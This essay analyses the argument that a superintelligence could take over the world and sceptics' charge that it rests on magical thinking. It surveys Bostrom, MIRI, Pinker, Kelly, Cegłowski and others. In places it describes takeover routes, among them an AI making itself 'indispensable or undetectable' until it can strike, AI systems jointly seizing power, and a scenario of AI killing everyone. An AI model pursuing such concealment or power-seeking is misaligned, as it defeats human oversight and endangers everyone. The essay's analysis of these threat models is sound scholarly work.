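# Scepticism about takeover by superintelligence and the charge of magical thinking

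## The takeover argument and the step that critics dispute

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive task. No such system exists yet. Some researchers and philosophers fear that one could take control of the world. Critics answer that this fear depends on magical thinking, because it treats intelligence as a power free of the limits that bind everything else. The disputed idea is older than the current AI boom. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay from 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom traced humanity's dominant position on Earth to the ingenuity of its brains and noted that machines could in principle process information better than brains do. In his 2014 book of the same name, he argued that the fate of humans would depend on a superintelligent machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

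Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence, and by a wide margin.
2. A large enough lead in intelligence would give an AI enough power to overrule humanity.
3. Such an AI may have goals that conflict with human goals.
4. So an AI takeover is possible.

The charge of magical thinking concerns premise 2, the power claim. The conclusion as stated here asserts only a possibility, but many proponents go much further. *The Problem*, a position paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and the institute's research leaders put its likelihood above 90 per cent if governments do not step in. To support that conclusion, the power claim must be that a superintelligence would almost certainly find a way to overrule humanity,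 rather than that it might.

Published versions of the argument differ in how openly they state this premise. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse a version with two premises, the first of which is that AI systems will keep improving their capabilities until they become extremely powerful. This wording conflates capability (what a system can do when asked) with power (its ability to change the world around it). Another reconstruction, which *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* summarises from a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, combines two claims in a single premise, that superintelligence is possible and that it would be out of human control. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, is more careful and distinguishes an AI that is capable of disempowering humanity from one that tries to. Bales, D'Alessandro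 and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise ask separately whether AI systems might seek power and whether they might obtain it.

Sceptics dispute different steps of the argument. The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes the first premise, at least as it applies to today's companies, holding in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build a superintelligence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the third. Proponents often argue that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any AI with goals would seek it. Thorstad replies that money would also help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but that this does not imply a willingness to rob a bank. The argument leads to catastrophe only if AI systems want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that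 they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

A critic can reject only the power claim and accept the rest of the argument. Such a critic may expect machines to reason better than any living physicist, and may even expect some of them to have alarming goals, but think that they would still depend on others to build what they need, as even the best physicist depends on others to build a particle accelerator.

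In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, then looked for the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of these concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values. The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of the field, but the pattern fits the power claim, which is about cause and effect. Two people can agree about what AI does today and that a takeover would be terrible, but still disagree about whether thinking better is enough to win.

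### The terms of the argument

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the third chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes his three forms of superintelligence and their strengths. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at any speed, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually bring about the other two, so all three can do the same things in the long run. In the short run, they face the outside world differently. The outside world seems very slow to a speed superintelligence, and a week-long experiment would last subjective centuries for a mind running ten thousand times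 faster than a human's.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, observing that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how explosive such growth could be. In the usual model, capability A grows at the rate kAʳ, where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability feeds further improvement. If r is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, it goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this second result depends on a hidden condition, which is that the time between one AI system and its successor must shrink towards zero. Otherwise, growth can still outrun every exponential, but capability stays finite at every date. Ord also expects something to stop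 the real process well before infinity.

An intelligence explosion would matter to the takeover argument mainly because it could affect how large a lead in intelligence becomes, and how suddenly. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals might gain a far greater advantage from those months than before, which Ord counts among the dangers. What a lead in intelligence would allow its holder to do is a separate question.

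Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position of technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a given lead is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. Even in the standard historical example, it is hard to tell whether the lead was decisive. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On*, a sceptical review of Bostrom's book, grants that the United States had such an advantage in 1945 as the only nuclear power, and credits its leaders with not using it. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader doubted that the advantage existed, arguing that the Soviet Union had just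 survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would command a modest fraction of the world's output if it became 10,000 times as productive. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could yield a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but saw little reason to expect one otherwise. In an interview that Koçak and colleagues analyse, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that nobody would keep such a lead for long because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry.

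A takeover happens when AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will, whether or not anyone dies. It does not require a single system with a decisive advantage. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers a world in which AI systems outnumber people and already run much of the economy and the armed forces, because humans put them there, and then seize further power by acting together. Bales distinguishes three ways this could disempower humanity. AI systems could dominate people by exerting illegitimate power over them, take away their capacity to build good lives, or disenfranchise humanity by leaving it without influence on the course of civilisation. The third comes closest to takeover as defined here. Extinction would disenfranchise humanity, but humans could also lose their influence and live on, even comfortably. So an argument that an AI could not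 kill everyone does not rule out a takeover. Bales also concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI power, and calls the case for expecting such power speculative.

### Direction, speed and scale

The systems in this dispute are already strong. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists this among several signs of how fast AI is advancing. The length of the software tasks that leading systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. According to a November assessment by the evaluation group METR, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their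 earlier rate since October 2025, and AI itself is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The loop that Good described has begun, though METR measured a speed-up and not yet an intelligence explosion.

Dan Williams, a philosopher, wrote the essay to work out what a sceptic can still reasonably say given such facts. It challenges the predictions that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Each prediction combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. The position Williams calls responsible scepticism disputes only the view about speed and scale. It accepts that progress is rapid, and it does not assume that human abilities rest on a mysterious mechanism that machines could never reproduce. It holds that self-improvement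 will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and change more gradual than the enthusiasts expect.

Williams leans towards this position but acknowledges that none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, so a responsible sceptic has to allow that the enthusiasts might be right. The enthusiasts also have a better forecasting record than many of their critics. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a proven record gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025.

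The power claim is largely about scale. It is the claim that enough intelligence brings enough power to prevail against several billion people and their institutions, though it fixes no date. A critic can therefore concede that systems will become more powerful as they get smarter, year after year, and still deny that they will become powerful enough to do this. But a critic who concedes this needs a reason why power would level off before that point, and "computers can't really think" is no longer an adequate one.

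### The practical-constraints argument

Critics' most common reason is the practical-constraints argument. Any mind, however able, must learn about the world from data and experiments, because thought alone cannot settle which of many possible accounts is true. To act on what it learns, it needs materials, time and the cooperation of other people, or machines that can replace them. Greater intelligence makes better use of these resources but does not supply them, so even a vast lead in intelligence may produce a much smaller lead in power.

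Proponents accept that such limits exist. MIRI asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. It concedes that their technology would not necessarily advance ten thousand times faster, just as a car that is a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. But it argues that clever planners need fewer tests. Designers of space probes, who cannot risk many failures, plan with great care and run cheap simulations first, and a very fast mind could treat every project that way. This is a reason to expect shorter delays, but how much shorter is an empirical question that the comparison with space probes does not settle.

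Critics use the practical-constraints argument in two ways, which require very different amounts of evidence. The more ambitious use is to prove that takeover is impossible. This requires showing that every route to power depends on something the AI cannot get, but objections of this type usually rule out one route at a time. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If Fearon is right, a disarming first strike would fail, but an AI might not need one to take over. Listing the things an AI would need also does not show that it would lack them. In the world that Bales describes, people have already handed many of them over to AI.

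The more modest use is to show that a takeover would be slower and easier to see coming. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make a similar claim about the economy, that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. This use requires far less evidence, because a few persistent bottlenecks are enough to cause a delay. A delay is valuable if rivals use it to catch up or governments use it to intervene.

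But critics who show that a takeover would be slow have not yet shown that it would be visible. Building a secret weapons plant takes time and leaves traces that inspectors can look for, whereas winning people's trust also takes time but looks from outside like ordinary good service. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively, and a system that made itself indispensable would gain from every year that its users waited.

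## What critics mean by magical thinking

The practical-constraints argument gives a reason to doubt the power claim. Critics who call the claim magical thinking go further and allege that its believers make a particular kind of mistake in their reasoning. Magical thinking ordinarily means expecting an act to bring about a result when nothing connects the two. Examples are a child who fears that an angry wish has made a parent ill and a gambler who blows on the dice for luck.

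In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly suggests that people waiting for superintelligence may resemble the cargo cults of the Pacific. During the Second World War, aircraft dropped food and goods on isolated islands, and when the flights stopped, cults grew up whose members prayed for more cargo. The islanders were right that someone could deliver goods from the sky, but wrong about the cause. The cargo had come because of factories, fuel and a war, which prayer could not replace. Someone who is right that superintelligence is coming could make a similar mistake by expecting thought alone to produce a cure or a weapon. Kelly says that people who like to think are drawn to "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back.

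Few critics keep to this meaning. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a survey of speculation about AI, lists magical thinking alongside religiosity and infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality, as if they were much the same thing. Critics make at least four different complaints: that proponents treat intelligence as a substance, that they treat it as unlimited, that nobody can test their claims, and that they believe those claims because of faith, self-interest or hype. Any one of these can be true of a proponent without the others.

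### A substance without limits

Critics often make two of the complaints together. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined and replied with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes a complaint that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power", which rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and ends in "perfect omniscience".

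The first half of that sentence is the complaint that intelligence is being treated as a substance. If intelligence were like fuel, more of it would make a mind better at everything. Pinker instead thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had made a similar point in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He objected to the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that a smarter mind could simulate any lesser one. Alexander answers that the argument needs only the common-sense meaning of intelligence. In that sense, he argues, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will pass humans. This answers the charge of believing in a mysterious substance, but evidence is still needed to settle how far different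 abilities rise together.

The second half of the charge, about omniscience, is that proponents treat intelligence as unlimited. Kelly says the idea of a superhuman AI depends on the belief that intelligence has "an infinite scale". He argues that temperature, space and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so reason is probably finite too, and humans might already be at or near the maximum.

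Other sceptics do not go that far. Cegłowski grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, but motorcycles do. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a human or sixty thousand times as smart, and nobody knows. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so at any particular level, including just below human ability.

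So the complaint doesn't apply to proponents who accept a finite ceiling. The claim about power requires a large enough lead, and a finite lead can be large enough. A critic who uses the ceiling as an objection would have to show that it is low.

Another version of the complaint is harder to avoid. Even a writer who accepts that a mind must be finite can assume that it could bring about whatever it wanted. Cegłowski compares the AI in these scenarios to a genie, which grants every wish but takes each one too literally. He is mainly concerned with the literalness, but it also matters that nobody in a genie story asks how the wishes are granted. A takeover scenario that doesn't explain how the AI gets what it wants does make the islanders' mistake. This is the form of the charge that the practical-constraints argument supports.

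### Claims that nobody can test

Cegłowski also calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it is interesting and "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar objection to claims about any imagined technology so far from today's that nobody knows its limits. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that the early literature on the subject "read like medieval theology", brilliant and intricate but out of touch with how AI was developing. He concedes that this abstract work clarified questions about control, which later helped more practical research.

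An earlier post by Newport, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, compares people who speak about superintelligence to a hypothetical speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone expects there to be one. Newport thinks people who speak about superintelligence also owe an explanation of why they expect it, and rarely give one.

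A claim about an unprecedented catastrophe can be scientific before anyone runs the experiment, if a good enough theory can take the experiment's place. Cegłowski's talk opens with an example. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The worry was legitimate, because nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and nobody could safely settle it by trying. The physicists calculated instead, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that good, which is a reason to distrust anyone who is certain that superintelligence will be either catastrophic or safe.

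Some of the argument has turned out to be testable. In 2022 Pinker and Alexander debated at length with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and previously unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow. Newport wrote in his post that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, which is no longer true.

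These forecasts were about capability, though. A good record in forecasting capability is a reason to consider proponents' claim about power, but no one has yet observed a contest between a superintelligence and a world that resists it.

### The religious parallel

The remaining complaint is about the believers, and one form of it compares their belief to religion. Cegłowski argues, roughly, that people who would never start out by believing in God imagine building something "functionally identical with God" and so find the comforts of faith another way. In this account, the AI is all-knowing and all-powerful, and is either benevolent or a devil. Believers think that time is short, the fate of the world is at stake, and the cause needs money. Kelly calls the superhuman AI "a religious idea at this moment and not a scientific one". Newport writes of companies intent on "summoning a digital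 God", and insisted in an earlier post that AI "is not magic; it's a technology like any other".

The parallel has some history. The Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that evolution was leading humanity towards union with God. In 1951 his friend Julian Huxley, a biologist and secular humanist, proposed a non-religious version of these ideas and suggested calling it transhumanism. Members of the movement that now has this name hope to improve human beings through technology, and they have long been prominent in discussions of superintelligence. One engineer, Anthony Levandowski, made the parallel literal by founding a church devoted to AI. He closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining money, about $172,000, to a civil rights fund. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he announced a revival in 2023, with a couple of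 thousand people joining in the worship of "things that can see everything, be everywhere, know everything".

Levandowski's church is poor evidence about people who fear AI, since he hoped for guidance from the machine and they hope that nobody builds it. Several items on Cegłowski's list also fit ordinary emergencies. People who warned of a coming pandemic said that time was short, that much was at stake and that they needed money, but nobody concludes from this that virology is a religion. The resemblance that matters is omnipotence, which is also the point of the genie comparison. If a scenario includes an omnipotent machine, a critic can point to the step that makes it omnipotent and doesn't need the comparison with religion.

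Newport gives a history of how the belief spread. In the early 2000s, groups devoted to hyper-rational thinking took an interest in threats to the survival of intelligent life. They reasoned that a very unlikely disaster can deserve a lot of effort if it would be bad enough, and they spent years working out what a rogue AI might do if one existed. After ChatGPT appeared, many of them slid from asking what would happen *if* superintelligence came to asking what would happen *when* it did.

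This complaint is better because it identifies a specific point where the reasoning could have gone wrong. A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the post's comments. The researcher argued that human brains do things far beyond those models using algorithms that people have yet to invent, "not magic". The researcher also argued that people can plan for something that could well happen within twenty years without being certain of it, just as governments prepare for war without proof that one is coming. The reply defends taking superintelligence seriously, but it would not justify confidence about the date, which is what Newport was criticising. Neither of them was arguing about whether a superintelligence would win.

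### The commercial explanation

Other critics think the belief serves the interests of AI companies. O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". On this view, a company that warns of catastrophe while building the technology can present itself as the only responsible guardian. Investors worry less about when a product will make a profit if it may be humanity's last invention. Governments that prepare for hypothetical disasters have less attention for the software that already times warehouse workers' movements.

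O'Sullivan's main evidence is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission was about profit all along. The episode shows that the commercial side was stronger than the board, but it is weak evidence about whether people at OpenAI sincerely feared superintelligence, and no evidence about whether that fear was justified.

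In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball considers whether the belief is sincere. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where such claims come from, and that most assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". Newport also suspects that the belief is mostly sincere. Conversations with people connected to the companies suggested that futurist conviction drives their riskier behaviour more than marketing does, although OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing may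 have added pressure.

Faith and profit are competing explanations for warnings about superintelligence, though critics often present them as one. A cynic who profits from predicting catastrophe and a believer who fears it can make the same claims. But they should behave differently when making those claims costs them money, and they should have started making them at different times.

The commercial explanation has three versions: companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, they want to distract the public from present harms, or they hope for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all three clearly false and uses both kinds of evidence against them.

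One reply is that people without company ties are just as worried. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72 per cent wanted safety research given higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning publicly about AI in 2023. Alexander counts both as independent of the big companies, though Hinton was independent only after he left Google. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million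 in shares.

Alexander's other main reply is that Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was discussing the danger from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. That conversation, with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, fills 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei spoke publicly about the fear that an arms race would push safety aside, and hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent such a race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept coming back to how to raise more money.

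This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the worry to sell products. It could still be true that companies benefit from a worry they sincerely hold, and repeat it more loudly for that reason. Much of O'Sullivan's case depends only on this weaker claim. The exchange between Amodei's adviser and Brockman slightly supports his case, because it shows that a company whose safety staff meant what they said also had people with commercial aims.

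The evidence about dates also does not weaken the religious explanation. Newport says the belief formed in small groups years before there was money in it, and a worried Amodei talking to Yudkowsky in 2013 fits that history. The survey is harder to reconcile with Newport's explanation, since 1,580 conference authors are a far wider group than one subculture. But the survey asked about AI catastrophe in general, so a respondent who answered 10 per cent may not accept the power claim as MIRI states it, and does not share MIRI's confidence.

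### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if the critics were right about all of this, and every proponent had come to the belief through religious longing or share options, the belief could still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of treating a belief's origin as settling whether it is true.

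The origins of a warning do affect how much to trust it. How far it should move a listener depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. If an executive would give the same warning either way, it is no evidence of danger. The same goes for a sincere believer whose community would have believed in the danger whatever the facts were. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million is a good reason to think him honest, but an honest person can still belong to such a community.

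A ratio of 1 does not change the listener's estimate of the danger. So exposing the believers' motives removes insiders' opinions as support for the takeover argument, but does not refute the argument itself. Ball's complaint about the news coverage is fair on these terms, because much of that coverage relied on the authority of insiders. The discount also applies to sceptics who have something to sell, and a man who runs a $3 billion AI company is not a disinterested judge of its safety.

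Cegłowski goes further and argues that the kind of people making an argument can be reason enough to dismiss it. He imagines visitors in strange robes who come to the door and make an unanswerable case that a UFO is on its way. What he calls the inside view is to weigh their arguments, while the outside view is to notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and close the door. He admits to being very easily persuaded, and cites an essay by Scott Alexander on the dangers of being argued into things. Taking the outside view is sensible for someone who cannot judge the arguments and has to rely on what usually happens with people of that kind, but the conclusion depends on which kind of people they are. AI researchers who worry about extinction look bad when grouped with the visitors in robes, but conscientious when grouped with the physicists of 1945, who also stopped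 to ask whether their work might end the world.

Pinker and Alexander have quarrelled over this too. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading the idea that people fear AI because they are male, paranoid or living unconventional lives. Pinker stands by calling most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", but denies calling Alexander names and says that attacking an idea "should not be confused with attacking a person". In a second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) starts from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligence covers the land with factories and solar panels, then uses biological weapons and drones to kill everyone. A reader can check each step of such a scenario, whatever its writers' motives were.

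### A test for magic

Checking the steps requires a criterion, because a story can be sober for nine steps and magical at the tenth. None of these critics supplies one that separates magic from mere surprise. The test for magic is a working criterion that keeps the useful part of their complaints. A step in a takeover scenario is magical if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it breaks known physics;
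- it assumes information or resources that the AI could not have;
- it gives no reason to expect that a way exists.

A proponent can meet the last condition without naming the way a superintelligence would take over, but must then give some other good reason to think that a way exists. Before there were aeroplanes, for example, birds gave people good reason to think that something heavier than air could fly, even though aeroplanes turned out to use propellers and fixed wings.

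Cegłowski's parody of Bostrom's argument contains a clear case of magic. Researchers building a robot that tells jokes go home one Friday, and the robot spends the weekend rewriting itself to be funnier. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human who ever lived. It tells the researchers a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else who communicates with it, until the species is extinct. No law of physics forbids this, but the outcome is implausible for two reasons. The robot had no audience all weekend, so it could not have learned what makes people laugh that hard, and nobody has any reason to think that a fatal joke exists.

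His clear example of the opposite is the atomic bomb. Someone explaining it to Isaac Newton, a serious alchemist, might have to say that people can now make a metal that never existed on Earth, and that two handfuls of it, brought together fast enough, will destroy a city. Newton would have taken this for mysticism. Yet by 1945 the bomb met every condition. Physicists understood the reactions, experiments had supplied the measurements, and a government had paid for the plants that produced the metal.

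An alchemist who had predicted the same explosion in 1680 would have been right but would have failed the test, because he had no reason to offer. A step that fails only because it lacks a reason is unsupported and can pass later if someone finds one, whereas a step that breaks known physics is impossible unless the physics is wrong.

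## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can grow

Talk of a large enough lead in intelligence seems to assume that intelligence is a single quantity, like height or weight. Pinker denies this. If he is right, a machine cannot have far more intelligence than a human, because there is no single quantity to compare.

### Pinker's argument

Pinker set out his reasons in two exchanges in the summer of 2022. Aaronson (2022) published the first, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, and a sequel followed a month later. Together, Pinker's contributions make a five-step argument.

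1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. A system's goals have to come from outside it, and no physical system knows all the laws of the world it inhabits.
3. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and different mechanisms serve them.
4. The general factor in human test scores does not change this, because it only summarises differences among people.
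5. So "superintelligence" names no single real thing, and engineers will build only "better and better gadgets".

Pinker supports the first step with an example from basketball. The same play is intelligent for a team trying to win and stupid for one trying to lose, and a play that is smart under professional rules can be stupid under college rules. He sees no reason to care whether the best driving program would also make a good babysitter, unless one thinks of intelligence as "some all-powerful elixir".

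The third step is the weakest. Pinker explains "using information" as performing computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. These are the same under college and professional basketball rules. A coach who moves from one to the other has to study a new rulebook, but doesn't have to relearn how to weigh odds or trace an effect to its cause. So even on Pinker's definition, one mechanism could serve a great many goals, and improving it would help with all of them. We would have to test a given mechanism to find out how many goals it serves.

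The fourth step concerns the general factor, or g. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, and g is the statistical factor that reflects this correlation. Pinker has long defended its use in studying how people differ, but he compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with powerful engines also tend to have good suspension and sound systems, so an overall rating is informative, but it doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He adds that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

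In correspondence with Pinker about AI, the writer Hanania suggested that the long fight over g, the general factor of intelligence, may have contributed to the mistake of picturing one linear scale that runs through all species and on to machines. He thought people came to picture this scale after defending g against poor objections had made them used to thinking of intelligence as something real.

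### Superpowers and square circles

Pinker's best-known comparison, between superintelligence and superpowers, is in the second exchange, which Aaronson published with a reply in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. He argues that although anyone can define "superpower" by listing abilities such as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise Superman, no single physiology provides all these abilities, and larger doses of steroids will not produce such a physiology. Machines do fly and see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and the word "superpower" doesn't help explain any of them.

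Pinker called superintelligence incoherent, and Aaronson replied that this confuses incoherence with physical impossibility. A concept is coherent, in his sense, if people could recognise an instance of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent but physically impossible, whereas a square circle is incoherent. Aaronson thinks superintelligence is clearly coherent, since a machine could be as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in insight as he was beyond an average person. A version of Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster would also count as superintelligent.

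Aaronson appeals to evolution to argue that intelligence far beyond ours is physically possible. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and limited energy all restricted the size of the human brain. Natural selection also never favoured people for understanding algebraic number theory. It would be a strange coincidence if a brain that evolved under these limits were close to the best that physics allows.

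Pinker answered that he meant only that superintelligence is incoherent in the way that superpowers are, because it "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". Aaronson responded by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about the computer and asks why one device would be good for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums. These abilities have nothing obvious in common, but they all turned out to depend on processing symbols, which one machine can do.

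Abilities that look unrelated can share a mechanism, as the computer shows, but some, such as flight and X-ray vision, need separate technologies. Pinker also fairly points out that engineers in the 1960s promised nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which break no law of physics but which nobody has ever had a good reason to build. He asks what incentive anyone would have to duplicate a whole human when it is hard enough to make a tool that does one thing well.

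Companies have an incentive to build general AI systems, because one system that can do most jobs is worth a great deal to whoever sells it. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes the company's goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The largest companies have trained general models, which now write software, translate and prove theorems, rather than building a separate tool for each job.

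### Many dimensions and no free lunch

In his essay on the myth of a superhuman AI, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, and a pocket calculator excels at arithmetic. Kelly therefore rejects the idea of a ladder of intelligence with insects at the bottom and humans near the top. He also expects trade-offs, because engineers can rarely make one design the best at everything.

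In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a mind works only as part of a situation that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. He asks whether a newly made human brain, placed in the body of an octopus on the sea floor, would survive for more than a few days. He also takes the "no free lunch" theorems to show that a problem-solving method can be intelligent only with respect to particular problems.

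David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known of these theorems in 1997. It concerns search algorithms, which look for good solutions by trying one candidate after another. Suppose that f assigns a value to each candidate, and that d is the list of values an algorithm has seen after m tries. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ that never try the same candidate twice,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

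where the sum runs over every possible f. Averaged over all possible problems, then, every algorithm does equally well.

For example, suppose three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a searcher wants to find a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. If the first box contains a 0, four ways remain, and the second and third boxes each contain a 1 in two of them. Opening the first box therefore doesn't help the searcher choose between the other two, so a clever rule for choosing does no better than a silly one.

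The result depends on counting all eight ways equally. If neighbouring boxes usually matched, the first box would give a clue to the second, and a searcher who knew this would do better. The real world is full of such regularities: objects persist, nearby places have similar weather, and the same causes have the same effects. Most of the problems in the theorem's average have no pattern, and nobody will face them.

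The theorem proves that no method is best in every conceivable world, which supports Chollet's view that a mind needs assumptions that suit its surroundings. But it does not rule out something that could beat humans in this world. Averaged over all conceivable worlds, humans are no better at solving problems than worms are. Humans also do well far outside the settings in which they evolved. They have walked on the Moon, and they visit the sea floor in submarines and bring back octopuses.

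Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked out a way to measure intelligence across many environments. With the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, he collected 70-odd expert definitions, and the two distilled them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg's doctoral thesis of 2008 expresses this as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the reward the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that could simulate μ. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. Simple environments count for far more than complicated ones, and they have regularities to exploit, so some agents can outscore others.

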